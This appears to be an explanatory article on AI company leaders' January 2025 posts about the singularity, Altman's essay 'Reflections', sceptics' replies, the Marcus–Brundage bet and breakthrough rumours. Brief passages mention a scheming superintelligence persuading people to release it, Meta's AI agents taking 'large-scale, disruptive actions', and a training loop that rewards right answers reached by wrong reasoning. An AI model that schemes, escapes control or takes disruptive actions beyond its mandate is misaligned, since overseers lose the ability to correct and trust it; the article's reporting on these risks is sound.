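# AI lab leaders' posts about the singularity, January and February 2025

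## Altman's six-word post of 4 January 2025 and the terms needed to read it

In January and February 2025, several people who run or work at AI companies wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that AI was close to a historic turning point or had perhaps already reached it. Many of them, and many of their readers, used the word "singularity" for a supposed point at which AI passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict or control. On Saturday 4 January, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted that he had always wanted to write a six-word story. The story was "near the singularity; unclear which side." The Current's newsletter item *Sam Altman's Tweet About AGI Causes a Stir* (2025) reproduces the post with a time stamp of 6:00 PM.

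A few minutes later, Altman offered two meanings for the first post in a second one, which Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025) quotes in full. One was the simulation hypothesis, the idea that people live inside a computer simulation. The other was "the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in the takeoff actually happens", where takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He added that he liked how the story "works in a lot of other ways too".

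### The simulation reading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the standard argument for the idea in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He assumes that consciousness depends on the pattern of computation in a brain and not on the material, so a detailed enough computer model of a brain would have experiences. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take very roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10^42 operations per second, so it could run an ancestor-simulation in about a millionth of a second. A "posthuman" civilisation, one that has acquired most of the technology that physics allows, might own a great many such computers.

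The rest is arithmetic. Let p be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, q the fraction of those that care to run ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Then the share of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

pqN / (pqN + 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage, that one in a thousand of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested one runs a billion. Then pqN is 1,000 and the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. Because N could be so large, the share stays low only if p or q is very close to zero. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation reaches the posthuman stage, almost none that reaches it runs ancestor-simulations, or we almost certainly live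 in a simulation. He gets from "almost everyone is simulated" to "I probably am" by adding the modest principle that people with no evidence about which group they belong to should match their confidence to the group's share.

Altman did not explain the link to his story, but readers can infer it. If the people of 2025 live in a simulation, whoever runs it may have passed the singularity long ago, while everyone inside still sees it ahead. The answer to "which side" then depends on whose history one counts. Bostrom's argument fits the post only loosely, because it works equally well if the posthuman stage takes hundreds of thousands of years to arrive, and so gives no reason to think that a singularity is near. On this reading, the post contained no news about AI research.

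### The takeoff reading

Altman's second meaning relates more closely to his job. It builds on an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

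One reason someone living through a singularity might be unable to date the critical moment is that exponential growth looks the same from every point on the curve. If an ability doubles every year, then in any year the last twelve months added as much as all the time before them, and the next twelve will add twice as much again. That is true in year 3 and in year 30, so no date stands out. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026) that from anywhere on an exponential, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". He concluded that people could identify a singularity only in hindsight.

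A smooth exponential has no critical moment, but other models of takeoff do, and it is still hard to see. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which runs away once each event triggers, on average, more than one further event. If the average is 0.99, the process shrinks to about 90% of its starting size after ten rounds; if it is 1.01, the process grows to about 110%. Noisy measurements could easily hide that gap, so people present when the average passed one could not have identified the moment from their data. After 500 rounds, the first process has all but died out and the second is about 145 times its starting size.

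In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected the event that triggered the singularity to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined one of them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

"Impossibility" is still too strong a word, because people will eventually be able to settle the question in hindsight. How long that takes depends on the speed of the takeoff. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event, and people living through a takeoff that fast would not stay confused for long. Altman's puzzle is harder to resolve if the takeoff is slow, as he had been suggesting it would be. In December 2024, as Time reported, he guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across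 most tasks, would arrive while "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with a long stretch between it and anything much greater.

### "Singularity" from Vinge to Kurzweil

Vinge traced the word "singularity" to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas his own version depended on minds greater than human ones. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four routes to such minds: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected the technology within thirty years and said that he would be surprised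 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a much wider public in 2005 and changed its meaning. In *The Singularity is Near*, he describes it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so ..." that it transforms human life irreversibly. According to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), the book bases this forecast on the idea that information technology grows exponentially and at a predictable rate. That let Kurzweil give dates, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, puts at around 2029 for human-level AI and around 2045 for a merger of people and computers. Altman's joke about which side of the singularity we are on works only if it is a point, as it is for Vinge, because the natural question about a period like Kurzweil's is whether we are in it.

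Most later uses of "singularity" mix three meanings. The first is that machines surpass humans, a claim about ability that tests could in principle check. The second is that machines improve themselves in a runaway loop, a claim about the rate of progress. The third is that the future becomes unpredictable, a claim about what people can know. One can be true without another. For example, AI might surpass people at most tasks and then improve only slowly because it lacks computing power or data.

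Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people were mixing up different meanings of "singularity", which he divided slightly differently: accelerating change (Kurzweil's school), an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can predict (Vinge's) and an intelligence explosion (Good's and his own). He argued that the mild forms of the three support one another but the strong forms conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes both that the future stays predictable and that smarter-than-human minds will not change the trend. Altman did not commit himself to any sense in the six words, but by using "takeoff" in the follow-up he leaned towards an intelligence explosion.

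### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

OpenAI has used two wordings for AGI. Its Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The 2018 wording is harder to satisfy in at least one respect, because it requires autonomy. A system that answered difficult questions better than people but could not complete a project would arguably meet only the 2023 wording. Time also reported a financial definition from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which AGI arrives when a system can earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profit, which was then set at $100 billion. Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview that Bloomberg published the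 same weekend as his post.

Superintelligence is beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, a definition close to the one Bostrom popularised in a 2014 book. Takeoff is the transition, at any speed, from roughly AGI to superintelligence. In 2023, OpenAI thought this transition might start slowly but would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages", and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. If it does start slowly, an observer would have the most trouble recognising a takeoff in its early part.

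### Where AI stood that week

OpenAI had just started selling reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The company showed the first, o1, in September 2024 and released the full version on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024). On 20 December it announced a successor, o3. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported that only safety researchers could apply to try o3 and that OpenAI had not confirmed a public release date.

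The public therefore had o3's scores but could not use the model. The score that caused the stir came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Simon Willison, a programmer who took live notes on the announcement, recorded scores of 8% to 32% for versions of o1, 75.7% for o3, and 87.5% for o3 with far more computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a genuine breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI. The model failed some very easy puzzles, and ARC Prize, which makes the test, expected it to score perhaps under 30% on the next version. On the cheaper setting, o3 cost about $26 a puzzle, at prices that ARC Prize later updated, compared with roughly $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, which makes its score a little harder to compare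 with those of earlier models.

Only weeks before the post, reports had suggested that AI progress was slowing. For years developers had relied on scaling laws, the observation that a language model's performance rises predictably as its size, training data and computing power grow. TechCentral's agency report *Trouble ahead?* (November 2024) cited two people familiar with Orion, OpenAI's next large model, who said that it had fallen short of the performance the company wanted. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter article from the same period, collected similar accounts from anonymous staff at Google and Anthropic. Its sources said that Orion's gain over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.

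Altman answered on X with "There is no wall", which Business Insider noted as one of several short, cryptic posts he had made. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also saw no levelling off, but acknowledged that progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, said that the age of scaling was over and that scaling "the right thing" now mattered more than ever. The psychologist Gary Marcus had been predicting for almost three years that adding data and parameters alone would stop improving models. By mid-February, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) considered the matter settled.

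Much of this was an argument about two different things. Returns from pre-training, the first and largest stage in which a model learns from text, could be shrinking while AI as a whole kept improving by other means. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank CFG, took this view. The o3 result fits it well, since ARC Prize wrote that nobody could have got those scores by giving GPT-4 more computing power. The result supports Marcus on pure scaling but counts against anyone who inferred that progress was ending. In the first week of January, nobody outside the laboratories could judge how far the new method would go.

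### How the press took the post

Fox Business put "cryptic, concerning" in its headline. The concern came mostly from the outlet's own definition of the singularity as technology that escapes human control and may end up "wreaking havoc on human civilization". It also recalled a November interview in which Altman, asked what excited him about 2025 and what was to come, replied "AGI". Fox Business took this as a hint that AGI could take off that year, and The Current went further, listing AGI by 2025 among his predictions. Altman had been asked what excited him, so his answer is weak evidence of a forecast. In the Bloomberg interview he gave a much looser date, some time in Donald Trump's presidential term, which runs to January 2029.

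The newsletter The Rundown AI (2025) asked whether something big was "brewing behind closed doors". It cited Altman's post alongside the o3 scores and an OpenAI researcher's post about creating superintelligence, but acknowledged that the company had drummed up hype before. The Current wrote that the message "really doesn’t say anything at all".

All three outlets had at least part of Altman's follow-up, which gives little support to the hidden-breakthrough theory. Neither of his meanings involves an unreleased system. The second even counts against the theory, because someone who thinks nobody can recognise the critical moment is unlikely to be hinting that he has. But Altman left room for the theory by welcoming "other ways" of reading the story, two weeks after announcing a model that almost nobody could try. He was also unsure only about which side of the singularity we are on; he stated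 "near" without qualification and gave no reason for it in either post.

### The posts in order

- 3 January 2025: Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, writes that he misses the days before the company knew how to create superintelligence, as VentureBeat (2025) reports.
- 4 January: Altman posts the six-word story and, minutes later, his two meanings.
- 5 January: Altman publishes the essay "Reflections", in which he says that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, posts a thread on how AI will upset society.
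- Mid-January: the writer Gwern Branwen speculates that OpenAI may have reached takeoff, according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*.
- 17 January: Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, complains of "vague AI hype".
- 20 January: Altman denies that OpenAI has built AGI.
- Late February: Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival company xAI, writes that we are "on the event horizon of the singularity".

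## The essay "Reflections" and the replies from sceptics and safety writers

Altman published "Reflections" on his blog on Sunday 5 January 2025, a day after the six-word story. The essay marks ChatGPT's second birthday, which had passed about five weeks earlier, and most of it looks back. "Reflections" recounts how ChatGPT grew to more than 300 million weekly users and how OpenAI's board fired Altman on a video call in November 2023, after which he returned within days. The essay never uses the word "singularity". Nearly all of its discussion of the future is in a few paragraphs near the end, and critics mostly replied to those.

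### What Altman committed himself to

The most quoted sentence is Altman's statement that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He claims to know a method, but he does not describe it, give a date or say that OpenAI has built AGI with it. His opening remark about models that "can do complex reasoning" suggests that he had reasoning models in mind. The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" makes the claim imprecise, because OpenAI's 2018 and 2023 definitions of AGI set different standards. Altman also writes, earlier in the essay, that there is "still so much we don't know".

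Altman defined AGI even more loosely in a long Bloomberg interview that came out the same day. He said he had no "deep, precise answers" about what counts as AGI, but he thought many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if it could do the remote job of a first-rate software engineer. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, took this as an admission of moving the goalposts. Software engineering is one job, whereas the definition in OpenAI's Charter covers most economically valuable work. A company could therefore know how to build an AI software engineer without knowing how to build AGI as the Charter defines it.

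In the interview, Altman also gave a date for AGI, which the essay does not: "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". According to VentureBeat, Bloomberg conducted the interview before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. Yet PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him in the interview describing a system that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI "with no custom work, just out of the box", which is o3's score. Either he already knew the result or Bloomberg added the exchange later. His claim of "no custom work" is generous, because OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the test's public training puzzles.

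"Probably" means a chance above one half. For comparison, TIME cites a survey in which more than 2,700 AI researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2027. The term has just over two years left, so Altman's forecast is still open. By August 2026 he had brought the date forward to 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (2026).

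The essay's only forecast for a specific year is about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Altman believes that in 2025 "we may see" the first of them "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". The quotation marks around "join the workforce" are his own, and because he writes "may", he would not be wrong if nothing happened. The claim about companies' output is firmer because people can check it.

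Altman writes that OpenAI is "beginning to turn" its aim towards superintelligence. This was news because the company had previously stressed that its mission was AGI, as TIME notes. In an earlier piece, Altman had written that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" (3,000 days is a little over eight years). Here he says only that "in the next few years, everyone will see what we see", and concedes that the subject sounds like science fiction.

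Altman hedges less about safety than about the essay's other subjects. He writes that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it "iteratively and gradually", so that society can adapt and the company can learn from what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

### Marcus's list and the evidence since

Gary Marcus replied on X that night and published his thread the next day, 6 January. In *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, he lists weaknesses he had pointed out for years, in some cases decades, and argues that nobody has a principled solution to any of them. He denies being "absolutely 100% certain" that AGI is not in sight.

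Marcus's main complaint is about distribution shift, when a model is given problems unlike those in its training data. As evidence he said that o1's performance dropped 30% on mathematics problems with small changes, such as new variable names. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates, and wrote altered versions of 100. In 63 of these they changed only the variable names and phrasing, which leaves the answer unchanged, and in the other 37 they also changed the numbers. Anyone who understood the original solution should do about as well on the new version. According to the published abstract, o1-preview, an early release of o1, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower on the variations. That is a relative drop of 47%, so Marcus's figure was, if anything, too low. The other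 eighteen models also did worse on the variations.

Memorisation of this kind cannot explain the mathematical results of 2026. OpenAI gave an internal version of its Astra model ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade, and it solved them. No answers existed for it to have memorised. However, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

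Marcus had expected the trouble to persist "outside of semi-closed domains where synthetic data can readily be generated", and mathematics, where a program can check a proof, is arguably one of those domains. Elsewhere his complaint has held up better. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026) tested six models, at least one of them from early 2025, on reworded questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. It reports an average loss of 7 points, rising to almost 20 in law and ethics. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) is stronger evidence because it covers current models. It had seven coding agents each make five attempts at tasks in unfamiliar codebases. Of 699 pairings of a model with a task, only 26 earned full credit on all five runs, and only 14 earned nothing on all five. The agents can usually do part of the job but can rarely be relied on to do all of it, which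 is close to what Marcus meant by struggling with "reliability in unfamiliar regimes".

Tests of common sense show a similar pattern. Of the 100 trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), eight models always answered ten correctly and never answered three correctly. The questions were meant to be trivially easy for people, but this was never formally tested. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When correct answers were required across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

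Part of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right are all right only 89% of the time. The test is also harder than everyday use, because it consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, caused 73% of the wrong answers. Marcus's "dodgy" is too strong for the text questions, on which the best models now make few mistakes.

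His explanation of hallucination, the confident invention of facts, dates from 2001. He argues that the systems lack separate, reliable records like those in a database. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard made a related complaint in July 2026, telling Fortune (2026) that models fill gaps in long proofs with plausible-sounding filler and could not yet write a delicate proof of 150 pages. The second claim was soon out of date. By November, Kelly and colleagues listed among recent advances a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a checker rejects filler, so a model that invents steps can keep trying until it has a real proof.

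News summaries and legal advice have no such checker, so users depend on the model's own estimate of whether it is right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. The model's estimates were useful for ranking the problems but "badly wrong" as probabilities.

Marcus's remaining worry was that OpenAI might not be able to run o3 at a profit, because reasoning models use more computing power on each answer. Prices have since become modest for the work the models do. OpenAI said each of its ten mathematical results cost less than $2,000. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, an attempt cost about $235 with GPT-6 Astra and about $105 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These are list prices, however, and don't show whether the companies make a profit.

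### The bet with Miles Brundage

A week before the essay, Marcus had already put his doubts into a form that someone could settle. His opponent was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years. In the terms they published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately;
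- do the same for a new novel;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- write Pulitzer-calibre books;
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
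- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. If it can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. The odds put less pressure on him than they seem to, because both men promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

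The two men must agree on a panel of judges, which has wide discretion. The panel may count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it, as long as it would take no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

The bet is still open. Before the advances of 2026, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. The mathematics task now looks within reach, but a later amendment requires the AI to convert 20 papers out of 20, from different areas, relying only on results that already exist in formal libraries or that it can build up to with a little more reading. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests the formalisation of advanced textbook mathematics, nine models between them solved 282 of 341 tasks, or 83%. At that rate, twenty successes in a row would have about a 2% chance. But the bet allows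 far more money and human help than a benchmark run does, and the large formal proofs of 2026 suggest that this extra effort makes up much of the difference.

The coding task may be harder for Brundage, since it must be done "reliably" and agents in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* fell short on reliability. He loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges decide that no AI can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, he needs all eight of the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Judges have no agreed way of measuring literary merit, so their taste could decide the bet.

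### Mowshowitz on the missing dangers

Marcus doubted that OpenAI could do what Altman described. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes at length about AI risk, objected to the plan because he took it seriously. In *OpenAI #10*, he asks how anyone can claim a direct path to AGI, answer a question about its risks and have so little to offer on them. He quotes two sentences as all that Altman's essay contains on safety and existential risk, the one on gradual release and one on OpenAI's wish to lead in safety and alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend).

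That count is slightly unfair, because Altman also writes of "the need to act with great care, while still maximizing broad benefit and empowerment", a line Mowshowitz quotes further down. But the line does not help Altman much, since he does not name anything that care would prevent, and neither "risk" nor "danger" occurs in the essay. Ten years earlier, as TIME recalls, he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

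Altman was more forthcoming about risks in the Bloomberg interview. He expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and said the long-term risks were real but hard to imagine precisely. He said he nonetheless believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

Mowshowitz and Altman disagree over the word "only". Mowshowitz guesses that gradual release has so far done more good than harm for safety, even though it speeds up the race between companies and lets the public get used to each step. He does not believe that a company can align a superintelligent system mainly by reacting to faults in present ones. That method works only if the faults of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones and people can still correct the first serious failure after it happens. Both conditions hold reasonably well for a chatbot that invents a court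 case. Altman gives no argument in the essay that they would hold for a system far more capable than the people supervising it, and OpenAI had written that it did not know how to reliably steer and control superhuman AI. In 2024 it had also disbanded the team working on that problem, after both of the team's leaders left.

Later events bear out Altman's short-term forecast but also show a limit of his method of learning from customers, because a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory needs safeguards before any customer uses it. In August 2026, IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI had isolated networks to contain critical cybersecurity hazards from Astra, a model it had not yet released.

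### The fundraising reading

Other critics focused more on Altman's motives than on whether he was right. The writer Ed Zitron told people on Bluesky to stop printing everything Altman says as though it were true. Benjamin Riley, who had worked at a bank that served Enron, saw similarities between that company and OpenAI. In March, Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers regarded such claims from AI companies as marketing spin. A year later, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likened many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches".

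Altman certainly had a financial motive. He writes in the essay that OpenAI had not known it would need "such a crazy amount of capital". TIME reported that the company was losing billions of dollars a year, had projected that annual losses could reach $14 billion by 2026 and expected no profit before 2029. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The plan would end control by the nonprofit whose board had fired Altman. When Altman wrote days later that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company", Mowshowitz retorted that Altman was trying to turn it into one. In September 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft signed a non-binding memorandum on their partnership, Keegan reported that OpenAI had to complete the conversion by the end of the year to secure $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank.

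OpenAI also had a financial interest in achieving AGI under its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. But the contract reportedly defined AGI by a $100 billion profit threshold and left the decision to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. The claim in "Reflections" that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" therefore had no effect under the contract.

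These facts explain why Altman would want investors to believe him. They are poor evidence that he was wrong, because he would have had the same motive if he were right. In December he had also guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", which is an odd claim to make if the aim is to attract investors. His financial motive is a good reason to give his confidence little weight by itself and to look at what he predicted.

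### What happened to the agents of 2025

The forecast about agents is the part of the essay that can now be checked. Companies did not get agents to do much of their work in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions about AI, marks the forecast as missed. The same site records a gold-medal score by Google DeepMind's AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so AI was still becoming more capable that year.

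Some companies were still struggling to reorganise around AI in 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report from August on Meta's abandoned attempt. Meta had planned to cut some teams by 60%, and AI agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions" during the attempt. *The Wire* also lists a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in fields that AI affects. If AI caused much of that fall, companies had begun to change how they hire, but the figure dates from a year and a half after the essay.

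Altman has conceded some of this himself. In *I'm delighted to be wrong about this*, Schwartz (June 2026) reported that Altman now thought people might be harder to replace with AI than he had expected. According to the French article *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux*, he had also believed that disruption would come very quickly after GPT-4 in 2023, and he blamed the delay on the economy's inertia rather than the technology.

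Inertia is probably only part of the explanation, because the agents were also not dependable enough. Even in November 2026, the best model in *OWE-Bench* averaged 54.6% on long engineering tasks. Taking the best of eight attempts at each task raised that to 68.3%, but an employer would have to pay for all eight, about $840 at list prices, and need some way of telling which was best. Altman's forecast was not strictly false, because he said "may", but it was too early as a guide to what companies would be doing by the end of 2025.

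## Staff posts, breakthrough rumours and Altman's denial of 20 January

Other people at OpenAI also posted about superintelligence around the weekend of Altman's story and essay. The first was Stephen McAleer, who works on the safety of AI agents. On Friday 3 January, the day before Altman's six-word story, he wrote that he "kinda" missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence", VentureBeat reported. His post implied that OpenAI now knew how. This was a bigger claim than Altman made two days later, when he claimed only to know how to build AGI.

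McAleer's later posts make it hard to tell how seriously he meant this. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #99*, quotes several from the first half of January. In one, McAleer calls controlling superintelligence "a short-term research agenda", and in another he asks how anyone could control a superintelligence that schemed, since it might persuade people to let it out. Thirteen hours later he joked, "Ok sounds like nobody knows", and said he had set aside some time on Monday. But someone who believed both this and his original claim would think OpenAI could build a superintelligence that nobody could control.

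Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, posted on 5 January that the world "isn't grappling enough with the seriousness of AI". In the thread, he said he expected AI to change domestic and international politics, the efficiency of markets and people's emotional dependence on one another, among other things. He also expected businesses and countries to need new strategies. Someone who knew of no secret breakthrough and thought AI would merely keep improving at its 2024 pace could have written the same thread.

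Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's staff were hinting that they knew how to build a superintelligence and would soon do so, not that they already had one. He was confident that they believed this and had information outsiders lacked, though he called them biased sources.

### What other companies' leaders said in interviews

Comparable statements from rival companies that month came mostly in interviews. Around 10 January, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and others would have an AI that "can effectively be a sort of midlevel engineer". He said that AI engineers would, over time, write much of the code in Meta's apps. His forecast concerned one occupation and had little bearing on superintelligence.

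Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in a CNBC interview in the week of Altman's denial, saying he was "more confident than I have ever been" that very powerful AI was close and that his doubts had shrunk a great deal in six months. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #100*, also reports Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than people at almost everything, including robotics, within two to three years, or by early 2028 at the latest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave no date but told the Financial Times that AI could threaten human civilisation if it ran out of control or if people put it to harmful uses. He asked the leading developers to be more cautious and to coordinate.

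Altman also said in an interview with the psychologist Adam Grant that he now thought a fast takeoff, within a single-digit number of years, was substantially more likely than he had before. A month earlier, he had described a long period between AGI and anything much more capable.

The academic Ethan Mollick wrote in an essay that people at all three major laboratories were now saying they were very close to AGI and knew how to build it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the companies used similar methods, hired from one another and all needed investors.

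### Gwern's explanation of the mood

In a mid-January comment on an online forum, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested why OpenAI's staff might have become so optimistic.

1. A reasoning model such as o1 attempts a hard problem many times. Most attempts fail, but a few reach the right answer.
2. OpenAI keeps a successful attempt, cuts out the dead ends and trains the next model on the clean version. The next model can then reach by something like intuition what its predecessor found by long search.
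3. The new model starts from a higher level, so its own searches solve harder problems, and these become training data for the model after it.

The second step matters because the gains from search alone soon level off, as Gwern says a stimulant's do after an immediate boost. But with even a short search, a model can match one that is hundreds or thousands of times larger and doesn't search, so training on the results is a little like training on data from a future model.

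Gwern suggests that a laboratory might make 1,000 attempts at a very hard problem and get one useful transcript. Suppose, for illustration, that training on such transcripts raises the success rate to one in 100. The same 1,000 attempts would then produce ten useful transcripts, and the laboratory would start to get its first successes on problems that were previously out of reach.

Gwern thought o1 was mainly useful for producing training data, and he was mildly surprised that OpenAI sold its strongest version at all. He suggested that staff would have been watching scores climb from one internal model to the next, like the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which "just keeps going up". They might have felt that they had "broken out" and that o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research, which would be recursive self-improvement, and "finish off the rest".

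Other people in the thread asked where the feedback would come from. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a computer can run a program or check a formal proof, but there is no comparable test of whether a model has summarised a book well. One person suggested that a second model grade each step. The doubter replied that the system could then never improve beyond what the grader knew. o1 had also reportedly reached right answers on Putnam problems with wrong proofs on nearly every question, so a loop that rewarded those answers would also reward the bad reasoning.

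This objection has held up fairly well, since the most striking results of 2026 came in mathematics, where checking is cheap.

Another explanation for the steep curve is that reasoning was a new technique. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, makes this point in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. A new technique often has many easy improvements left to make in computing, data and efficiency, so its first gains are fast. Staff would have seen a rising curve under either explanation, and they could not have known from a few months of data whether it would flatten.

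McGrew also says that reasoning spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in "just a few months", which counts against the idea that OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January and claimed that it roughly matched OpenAI's o1.

### How the hypothesis became a rumour

Nolan reported in Fortune on 20 January that Gwern had theorised that OpenAI "may have" broken out. Gwern's comment reads "There may be a sense that they've 'broken out'", which is a guess about how the staff felt. Nolan's paraphrase leaves out "a sense" and so turns the guess into a theory about what OpenAI had achieved.

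Gwern later added a note complaining of the "absurd response" to his comment. He said he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to, and that he was "trying to figure out what they think". He wrote that until skills learned in one field carried over to distant ones, this kind of training might be a one-time trick that raises benchmark scores before progress returns to its normal pace. Nolan's article contains none of this, though Gwern may have added the note after the article came out.

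A commenter in the same thread asked which OpenAI employees were supposed to be euphoric. The commenter had found anonymous X accounts posing as insiders and claiming that OpenAI had achieved superintelligence or would within weeks. None had offered any proof of working there. One said he could leak secrets safely because he had "dirt on several top employees". The commenter thought confirmed employees were mostly silent or carefully playing down the excitement. Gwern replied that he had meant Altman, Noam Brown, the former employee Miles Brundage and others, not the anonymous accounts.

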